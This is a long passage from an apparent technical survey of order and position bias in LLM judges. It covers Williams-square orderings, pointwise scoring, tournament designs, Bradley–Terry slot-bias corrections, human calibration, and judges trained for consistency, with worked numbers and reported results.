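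But rotation keeps neighbours together. In three of the four rotations of A, B, C, D, response B comes right after A. If A is excellent and the judge marks down whatever follows an excellent response, B loses points in all three.

### The Williams square

A *Williams square* balances both slots and immediate neighbours. Li and Ding describe it as a set of orders in which every item fills each slot equally often and follows each other item equally often. The square for four responses has four orders:

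| Call | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each column contains every number once. Along the rows, 1 comes right before 2, 4 and 3; 2 right before 4, 3 and 1; 3 right before 1, 4 and 2; and 4 right before 3, 2 and 1. Every response therefore comes right after every other exactly once.

The numbers in the first row of the square go up by 1, then 2, then 3, returning to 1 after 4. Each later row adds 1 to every number in the row above, wrapping around in the same way. Every row therefore makes the same moves from a different starting point, so no pair of neighbours repeats in the same order.

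The invented judge from the discussion of training rewards scored responses of quality 8, 6, 3 and 5. It lowered a score by half the previous response's distance from the group mean if that response was above the mean, and raised it by the same fraction if below. To show the benefit, the table applies this rule to a single order, its four rotations and the Williams square.

| Quality | Score in the order 8, 6, 3, 5 | Average over four rotations | Average over the Williams square |
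|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.00 | 8.19 | 8.31 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.81 | 2.69 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 5.94 | 4.94 |

Rotation leaves the middle two responses in the wrong order, while the square orders them correctly with the same number of calls. The gaps between the square's averages are slightly too large, but all by the same proportion, so GRPO would compute the correct advantages from the averages.

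The square helps less with real judges. Li and Ding simulated six items, one of them slightly better than the rest, and picked the item with the highest acceptance rate over 6, 12 or 18 batches. With the formula fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favors the first slot, the square found the best item more often than random shuffling did, by 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 percentage points. With 18 batches, accuracy was 48.1% with random shuffling and 51.2% with the square. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose acceptance rate hardly varies between slots, the differences were −0.5, −0.1 and −0.5 points, which is no detectable gain. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smallest gain for Claude could also be chance.

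The benefit shrinks with longer lists because the first slot is a smaller share of the list. The square also balances only which item comes immediately before each one, while Claude's verdicts depend on the previous three. One square is enough for any even number of items, but the usual design for an odd number needs two, so three responses require all six possible orders. Li and Ding also randomly assign the items to the square's numbers and redraw the assignment for each new square.

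### Judging each response alone

Pointwise judging, in which the judge sees one response per call, removes every effect of the other responses, provided that each call starts a fresh conversation. Judging n responses takes n calls.

The main drawback of scoring responses one at a time is that the scores cluster together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve open-weight judges score 5,000 pairs of responses this way. Some judges gave even the less preferred responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. The table compares the scores from a 70B Llama 3 model with GPT-4's preferences.

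| Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Preferred response scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The finer scale broke more than a third of the ties, mostly in the right direction, but it also produced more reversals. Scores also varied when repeated at temperature 0.7, with even the steadiest judges giving their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. These are older models, but GPT-5.4 also produced many ties in Lail and Markham's test.

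Averaging several scores helps, as it did in that test. With access to the judge's probabilities, an evaluator can get a similar result from one call by weighting each possible score s by its probability p(s):

weighted score = Σ s × p(s)

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, can separate responses that would otherwise tie. If a judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives another an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9, it will most likely output 8 for both, but the weighted scores are 8.4 and 8.2. Across ten benchmarks, Girrbach and colleagues found that weighting raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 80% but lowered that of Qwen3 14B from 74% to 64%, apparently because Qwen3's probabilities were poorly calibrated. The method therefore needs to be tested on each judge.

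### Telling the judge about position

Adding a sentence about position bias to the judge's prompt requires no extra calls, but its effect is unpredictable. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) told judges that the order was arbitrary and warned them against favoring the first response. They measured how often the verdict on 500 pairs stayed the same when the order was swapped.

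| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

The warning made two judges more consistent and Claude slightly less so. Claude's change is about nine pairs and could be chance. The warning may instead have pushed Claude the wrong way, since Claude Opus 4.6 already leaned towards the second slot in the advertisement test. For the last column, the judge checked its first verdict for bias and then decided again, which helped Claude and Gemma but not gpt-oss-120b.

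Feng, Meng and colleagues tried to shift the verdicts by falsely stating that the better candidate was usually in a particular slot. They measured the lean towards the first slot as the first slot's share of verdicts minus the second's. Telling Qwen that the second candidate was usually better cut its lean from 21 to 3 percentage points. Telling Gemma that the first was usually better increased its lean from 10 to 14 points, with almost all of the increase on one of the three benchmarks.

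This experiment shows that a clause can offset a known lean by adding an opposite one. It doesn't show that the same clause can help one judge and harm another, because the judges received opposite statements. Even for Qwen, the offset created some new errors. The share of comparisons in which all four votes went to the first slot fell from 11.0% to 4.2%, but the share in which all four went to the second rose from 1.0% to 3.1%.

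Strict instructions can also make a judge less discerning. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* told judges, in increasingly firm terms, to ignore citations. Worse answers no longer won because of their citations, but the judges then declared ties between answers that people could clearly tell apart. They still recognized factual errors, so a test containing only clear mistakes would have missed this problem. An evaluator who adds an instruction about position should check whether the judge starts declaring similar ties.

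### What each design removes and costs

The table assumes additive slot effects. The number of calls can be misleading because the judge reads every response in a listwise call but only one in a pointwise call, so the last column counts the total number of responses the judge reads.

| Design | Position effect | Contrast with neighbours | Influence of a third response | Judge calls | Responses read for n = 8 |
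|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffled list | Becomes random | Becomes random | Remains | 1 | 8 |
| Three shuffled lists, combined | Shrinks | Shrinks | Remains | 3 | 24 |
| Rotated lists | Cancels | Remains | Remains | n | 64 |
| Williams square (even n) | Cancels | Evens out for the previous response | Remains | n | 64 |
| All pairs, one random order | Becomes random | Only the rival matters | None on the pair's verdict | n(n − 1)/2 | 56 |
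| All pairs, both orders | Cancels | Only the rival matters | None on the pair's verdict | n(n − 1) | 112 |
| Knockout, both orders | Cancels | Only the rival matters | None on the pair's verdict | 2(n − 1) | 28 |
| Separate scores | None between responses | None | None | n | 8 |
| Clause about position | Unpredictable | Remains | Remains | No extra | No extra |

None of these designs eliminates a preference for length or a confident tone, although separate scores reduce it.

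### Picking one winner

With four or five responses, comparing every pair in both orders is practical and gives the judge several chances to pick the best response. For longer lists, a knockout tournament requires fewer comparisons. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) pairs the candidates and advances each winner, so choosing among n responses takes n − 1 comparisons, or 2(n − 1) calls with order swaps.

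A knockout tournament can eliminate the best response early. With eight responses, the best one must win three matches, so it wins the tournament 73% of the time if its chance of winning each match is 90%, and 51% of the time if that chance is 80%. The tournament's designers report that early elimination was rarely a concern in practice, but their candidates were solutions to problems with correct answers, where a good judge may have a clear favorite. For open-ended writing, it makes sense to judge every match in both orders and settle conflicts by averaging graded verdicts or probabilities. Leaving the result undecided is better only when a wrong winner would do much more harm than having no winner.

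### Producing a full ranking

For a short list, comparing every pair of responses in both orders is the safest choice. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) ranks translations this way, giving a candidate 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, then adding up the points.

A third response can't affect the verdict on a pair, but it can affect the totals. Suppose the full and short responses tie, the full one beats the padded one, and the short and padded ones tie. The totals are 1 for full, 0 for short and −1 for padded, so the full response ranks above the short one only because the padded one was included. The win over the padded response may be useful indirect evidence of quality. But someone could also raise a response's rank by submitting weak copies of it, so entrants shouldn't control how many responses they submit.

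The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of responses, and 20 responses make 190 pairs. A *Swiss tournament* requires fewer comparisons by matching candidates with similar records. As *ArenaRL* (2026) describes it, n candidates play about log₂ n rounds of n/2 matches, so eight candidates play 12 matches instead of 28. *PsychePass* reports that a four-round version gave nearly the same ranking as comparing all pairs, at about half the cost.

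Having the judge rank responses in lists costs even less. In simulations, *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) found that list-based rankings were less accurate than rankings from the same number of direct comparisons, but gave better results for the same budget. For an even number n of responses that fit in one prompt, using a Williams square to order the responses across n listwise calls is better than shuffling them randomly for each call, although the expected gain is small.

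### Training rewards

For training rewards, random order should be the default, because it turns slot effects into noise that averages out over many groups.

Judging a pair a second time with the order swapped removes noise only if the verdict flips. If 20% of pairs flip, the other 80% of second calls repeat the first verdict, so the budget may be better spent on comparing new pairs. Swapping is more valuable when the judge flips often or the group of responses is small. The evaluator should then average the two verdicts and keep any difference in strength between them.

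Comparing all pairs isn't always necessary. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the current best, median and worst ones, so each response needs only about three comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, ran repeated knockouts and redrew the matches at random each time. With eight responses, one knockout takes seven comparisons, so four knockouts take 28, the same number as comparing all pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports and scored the results on Deep Research Bench.

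| Reward | After the first pass through the data | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Separate overall scores | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| All pairs (28 comparisons) | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three knockouts (21 comparisons) | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts (28 comparisons) | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Both comparative rewards beat the separate scores, but the table doesn't show that knockouts are better than all pairs. Three knockouts led after the first pass and fell behind after the second, while four did the reverse, which suggests that training runs differ a lot by chance. Qwen2.5-72B both supplied the rewards and graded the reports, so the policy may have learned that model's preferences.

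When a reward depends on a fixed pass mark, separate scores averaged over several calls are a better choice than relative verdicts.

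## Statistical correction and trained judges

When changing the prompt's layout can't prevent an order effect, an evaluator may still be able to estimate the effect from the verdicts and subtract it. Developers can also train a judge to depend less on order.

### Adding a slot term to the Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that candidate i beats candidate j are the difference between their scores, sᵢ − sⱼ, which leaves no room for position. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, add a term for it. When judge k sees candidate i in slot A and candidate j in slot B, the core of their model is

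log-odds(i beats j) = γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + βₖ

Here βₖ is the judge's slot bias, which is positive if the judge favors slot A. The *sensitivity* γₖ is how strongly the judge's verdicts respond to a difference in quality. The full model also has terms for response length and for any preference the judge has for responses from its own model family. A fitting program finds the parameter values that best predict all the verdicts together.

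Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 1 compares candidates X and Y on 100 prompts in each order.

| Order | X wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| X in slot A | 88 of 100 | 2 |
| X in slot B | 50 of 100 | 0 |

A model with a slot term estimates the quality gap and the bias at 1 each, because their sum is 2 and their difference is 0. Without that term, 138 wins in 200 comparisons (69%) correspond to a gap of only 0.8.

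The gap shrinks even though X appeared equally often in each slot, because averaging win rates over both orders understates the better candidate's lead. An uneven design shrinks the gap further. If X were in slot A in only 40% of comparisons, the estimated gap would fall to 0.63.

For responses of nearly equal quality, Liu and colleagues show that leaving out the slot term shrinks the estimated sensitivity to about 1 − D² of its true value. D is slot A's share of wins minus slot B's when the two responses are equally good. If a judge gives slot A 90% of these wins, D is 0.8 and the estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value. If a judge gives one slot 65%, the estimate is about 91% of the true value, so the correction matters much less for judges that only slightly favor one slot.

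### What the correction changes

If one judge gives all the verdicts and the order is balanced, shrinking every gap has little effect on the ranking. This shrinkage matters more when an evaluator combines several judges and uses their estimated sensitivities to decide which ones to trust.

Liu and colleagues tested their formula on published verdicts from 18 judges. They estimated each judge's slot bias on 594 questions and its sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the slot term. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the shrinkage from leaving out the slot term closely matched 1 − D². For example, adding the term raised Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67. In a related comparison, averaging each pair over both orders left Llama 4 Scout with 54% of its corrected sensitivity, while the median judge kept 93%.

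The correction doesn't work for every judge. A 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs picked the first response in more than 99% of verdicts on swapped pairs, so its verdicts contained almost no information about the responses' quality. Its sensitivity was still zero after the correction.

Across four datasets, the slot term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%. This mainly shows that knowing the slot helps predict the judge's verdicts, not that the resulting ranking is better. Human votes provide more relevant evidence about the ranking, but the results are less impressive. On MT-Bench, the model without a slot term ranked claude-v1 above GPT-4. Adding the term reversed the two, so the ranking of all six candidates matched the human ranking, but the error in predicting individual human votes fell by only about 1.5%.

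Including the slot term did change which judges ranked lowest in estimated sensitivity. On one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20. Dropping the three least sensitive judges would have removed a different set on three of the four datasets.

### When the data can't reveal the bias

A slot term is useful only if the comparisons can separate the effect of slot from response quality. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *DIAL* that if the comparisons link all the candidates, presenting even one pair in both orders is enough in principle, though a precise estimate takes many more.

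A benchmark that always puts the candidate in slot A and the same baseline in slot B fails this test. A one-unit bonus for slot A would produce the same verdicts as making every candidate one unit better. The evaluator could still rank the candidates against each other, but couldn't tell how many were actually better than the baseline.

### Calibrating with a few human comparisons

Removing slot bias shows what the judges prefer, which may differ from what people prefer. DIAL addresses both problems. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks that also had human labels, with every pair in both orders. Their method has three steps:

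1. Estimate a slot bias and a set of candidate scores for each judge.
2. Extract the pattern that the judges' scores share, called the consensus.
3. Use human comparisons to adjust the consensus.

In the simplest version, the human scores equal the consensus multiplied by a single number, and the human comparisons only have to determine that number. Ranking 20 candidates from human comparisons alone means estimating 19 numbers. With n human comparisons, the expected excess error in predicting human choices, measured as log loss, is about

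(number of values to estimate) / 2n

With 200 comparisons, this is 0.048 for the human-only ranking and 0.0025 for the calibrated consensus. The second figure leaves out any real disagreement between people and the consensus, which more data won't remove. The simplest version multiplies by a positive number, which can't change the order of the candidates, so if the judges collectively overrate one of them, that error remains.

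An adaptive version therefore lets the human comparisons change the consensus. It minimizes the error on human choices plus λ times the error on the judges' verdicts, and picks the λ whose fit should best predict human comparisons left out of the fitting. A λ of zero uses only the human data, while a very large λ leaves the consensus fixed.

Cai and colleagues tested both versions on 20 candidates from Chatbot Arena. With all the AI verdicts, both agreed well with held-out human rankings even when they used few human comparisons. A ranking from people alone was sometimes impossible to compute with fewer than 800 comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model has no finite score for a candidate that wins or loses every time. With only 2,000 AI verdicts, more human data improved the adaptive version but hardly improved the fixed consensus.

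The slot terms mattered most when the data were lopsided. In one test, the researchers kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons and added eight artificial judges that chose the first response 90% of the time. The versions with slot terms remained stable, while those without them got worse.

### Comparing two groups of items

More data can make the wrong statistical model more misleading. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals from a model without bias terms contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts but 36% of the time with 10,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

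Li and Ding show that the same thing can happen when an evaluator compares the average acceptance rates of two groups, such as answers from an old and a new version of a model. They define a group's quality as the average of its items' qualities θ on the log-odds scale. Here are two groups of two items, with no order effects at all:

| Group | Item qualities | Average quality | Acceptance rates | Average rate |
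|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 and 2 | 2 | 88% and 88% | 88% |
| Uneven | 0 and 4 | 2 | 50% and 98% | 74% |

The groups have the same average quality, but their acceptance rates differ by 14 points because the logistic curve flattens near the top. Raising an item from 2 to 4 increases its acceptance rate by 10 points, while dropping it from 2 to 0 lowers it by 38. Near the bottom of the curve, the uneven group has the higher rate. Items at −4 and 0 average 26%, compared with 12% for two items at −2.

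Neither shuffling the items nor using a Williams square helps, because the 14-point gap comes from the shape of the curve. Judging more batches only narrows the margin of error around the gap, so a statistical test gives stronger evidence that the groups differ in quality.

Li and Ding simulated this with two groups of 15 items that had equal average quality but very different spreads. They applied a test that should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. With average acceptance rates, it did so in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% of those with 150.

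Their alternative is to fit the serial model of the judge's verdicts, estimate each item's θ and compare the groups' average θ. A *Wald test*, which divides the estimated difference by its standard error, then had a false-positive rate of 3.8% to 5.5%. When one group really was better and the spreads were equal, the fitted model detected the difference almost as often as the simple averages did.

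The simulations give the fitted model an advantage because they generated the verdicts from the same formula. Li and Ding also tried a judge influenced by its last three verdicts while fitting a model that included only the last one. This time they estimated uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which resamples whole batches. The approximation worked, but 30 batches weren't enough for this test. As the number of batches increased from 30 to 150, the fitted model's false-positive rate fell from 24.5% to 5.5%, while the rate for simple averages rose from 26.0% to 70.5%.

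The simple averages, 88% and 74%, are the right figures if an evaluator wants to know what share of each group the judge will accept. They are misleading only as evidence that the typical item in one group is better.

### A test with real verdicts

Li and Ding applied both calculations to a comparison of two statistical methods for finding related terms in research papers. Three judges read 30 pairs of terms, 15 found only by one method and 15 only by the other, and decided whether the terms in each pair were meaningfully associated. An earlier human evaluation had favored the newer method. The table shows the results after 160 batches.

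| Judge | Average acceptance rates | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Newer method better | Newer method better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | Newer method better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older method better | No clear difference |

The fitted model never contradicted the human evaluation, while the simple averages contradicted it once, with high statistical confidence. But that evaluation comes from the 2020 paper, co-written by Li, that introduced the newer method, so it is a weak standard for judging which results are correct.

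The fitted model also depends on the prior distribution that Li and Ding used to keep estimates finite when a judge's verdicts are unanimous. If a judge always accepts an item, the data show that the item's θ is high but not how high. Gemini gave the same verdict in every batch for 60% of the pairs, so the choice of prior could considerably affect its group averages.

### Rewarding a judge for consistency

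In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models as judges that reason before deciding. They trained the judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, in which one response was meant to be worse. For some prompts, a model produced the worse response by answering an altered version of the user's request.

They put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and tried two rewards. The first gave the judge a point for each correct verdict. The second, a consistency reward, gave a point only if the judge was right in both orders. They also trained a pointwise version, which scored each response separately and earned a point if the better one got the higher score.

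The table shows results for the 8B models on pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. Average accuracy is calculated from the reported figures for both orders, with a tie between pointwise scores counted as half right.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 58.0% |
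| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Pointwise version | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |

Training reduced flips, but showing both orders did not reduce them further on these pairs. Showing both orders did seem to help on the much smaller JudgeBench, where flips fell from 32.9% to 27.7%.

The consistency reward reduced flips further but did not make the judge more accurate on average. Since every flip includes one right verdict, as Shaik and colleagues point out, a judge that stops flipping may settle on the right response or the wrong one. The share of pairs that J1 got wrong in both orders rose from 22–24% (depending on which reported figures are used) to 27%. When J1 stopped flipping on a pair, it therefore settled on the wrong response about as often as the right one.

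The pointwise version was right far more often under the strict measure, which counts every flip as a failure, but its average accuracy was about the same as the pairwise judges'. Its advantage is that it rarely leaves a pair undecided. Whitehouse and colleagues call pointwise judges inherently consistent, but this applies only to the order of the responses, since Xu and colleagues found that the order of the options in a rubric affects pointwise scores.

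Model size made a bigger difference than the consistency reward. A 70B version trained on both orders flipped on 21.9% of the pairs and averaged 72.6% accuracy. It flipped on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 2.0% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in Norman and colleagues' study, although the two tests may not have used the same pairs.

### Newer trained judges

Judges trained in 2026 combine several of these ideas. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models in three stages. The first stage taught the models to follow a rubric. The second used pairs of good and bad judgments in which the order, length or format of the answers varied while their meaning stayed the same. The third rewarded a model when its pointwise and pairwise verdicts agreed.

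The 8B model's agreement with human labels on the PandaLM test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, which targets order and similar biases, it reached 75.7%, about one point lower. Omitting that stage lowered agreement by 1.2 points on a second test and by 3.4 points on a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built with the same process as their training data. Agreement with labels doesn't show how much of these gains came from fewer flips.

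*ConsistRM* (2026) describes a judge trained on its own labels, with consistency as a guide. The paper reports substantially less position bias under a measure that requires consistent judgments in both orders. Consistent errors are a particular concern in self-training because they can pass a consistency check and become training labels.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* randomizes the order during training and reports stable accuracy whether the test pairs appear in their original, reversed or random order. Stable accuracy is weaker evidence of consistent verdicts than a low flip rate. Before training, J1's base model was right 54.7% of the time in one order and 54.1% in the other, yet 44.1% of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped.

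### Reweighting the training data by position

Models that rank search results can learn a related bias toward early passages, because their training lists usually come from a simpler search system that already puts relevant passages near the top. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* corrects for this with *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives more weight to cases that the bias makes rare.

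The researchers first shuffled the passages for 3,000 queries ten times each and had an existing model rank them. The propensity ω is how often the model moved a passage from a given input position to a given rank. During training, they divided the loss for each pair of passages by the product of the two propensities:

adjusted loss = ordinary loss / (ωᵢωⱼ)

Suppose the model moves the first passage in a shuffled list to the top 15% of the time and the last passage 3% of the time. A training pair in which the last passage belongs at the top then gets five times the weight of an otherwise identical pair in which the first passage belongs there. The researchers also rearranged the training lists so that relevant passages appeared in many positions.

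They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which gives the most credit for relevant passages near the top of the first ten results. Shuffling the input lowered the average score from 51.6 to 49.8 out of 100 for a similar model without these corrections, and from 52.4 to 52.0 for the corrected model. The corrected model therefore ranked passages better and was less sensitive to order. These scores reflect the combined effect of the weighting and the rearranged lists.

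The corrected model did worse than competing models when the relevant passage was already among the first three. In search, an early position is evidence of relevance, so a model that ignores it loses information. When an AI judge sees responses in random order, position provides no such evidence, so the correction shouldn't cause this problem. However, no experiment here tested the method on such a judge.

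### Effects that a slot term misses

A slot term captures only a judge's average preference for one slot. GPT-5.4's flips in the advertisement test nearly cancelled out, so its fitted slot bias would be close to zero and the correction would remove almost none of them.

A slot term can fail to capture contrast for the same reason. The invented judge adjusted each score according to how good the previous response was. Its average adjustment in every slot is exactly zero over all the orders, because good and bad predecessors balance out. A model with slot terms would detect no bias, even though the judge ranks some responses wrongly.

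Li and Ding's model comes closer, but it would still need a term for the previous response's quality. Training a judge on swapped pairs doesn't address the previous response's influence either, because a pair contains no third response and no earlier score.

Slot bias can also vary from one pair to the next. When Cai and colleagues simulated large random variation between pairs, DIAL's error roughly doubled or tripled but was still about half that of a ranking based only on human comparisons. The variation in real judges may do more harm. Yin and colleagues found that some models favored the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. If most pairs appear in only one order, a single slot term would overcorrect some pairs and undercorrect others.

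### Using a correction on another judge or task

Slot biases differ too much between judges for one correction to work for all of them. On the same set of summaries, Zhang and colleagues estimated biases of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means the judge favors the second slot. Applying Claude's correction to DeepSeek would give the first of two equally good summaries a 90% chance of winning.

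Training can also change which position a judge favors. On JudgeBench, J1 trained with the ordinary reward was right on 63.1% of pairs in the original order and 51.4% in reverse. With the consistency reward, it was right on 52.3% in the original order and 64.6% in reverse. The pairs were the same, so the judge's preferred position had probably switched, and a correction estimated for the first version would have made the second one worse.

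A correction may also fail when the same judges evaluate new material. Cai and colleagues compared the consensus they had estimated with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, where most prompts are in English. In every usable split of the full data, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that this overall consensus matched human preferences on the non-English prompts. When they estimated a new consensus from the non-English prompts alone, the test no longer rejected a match.
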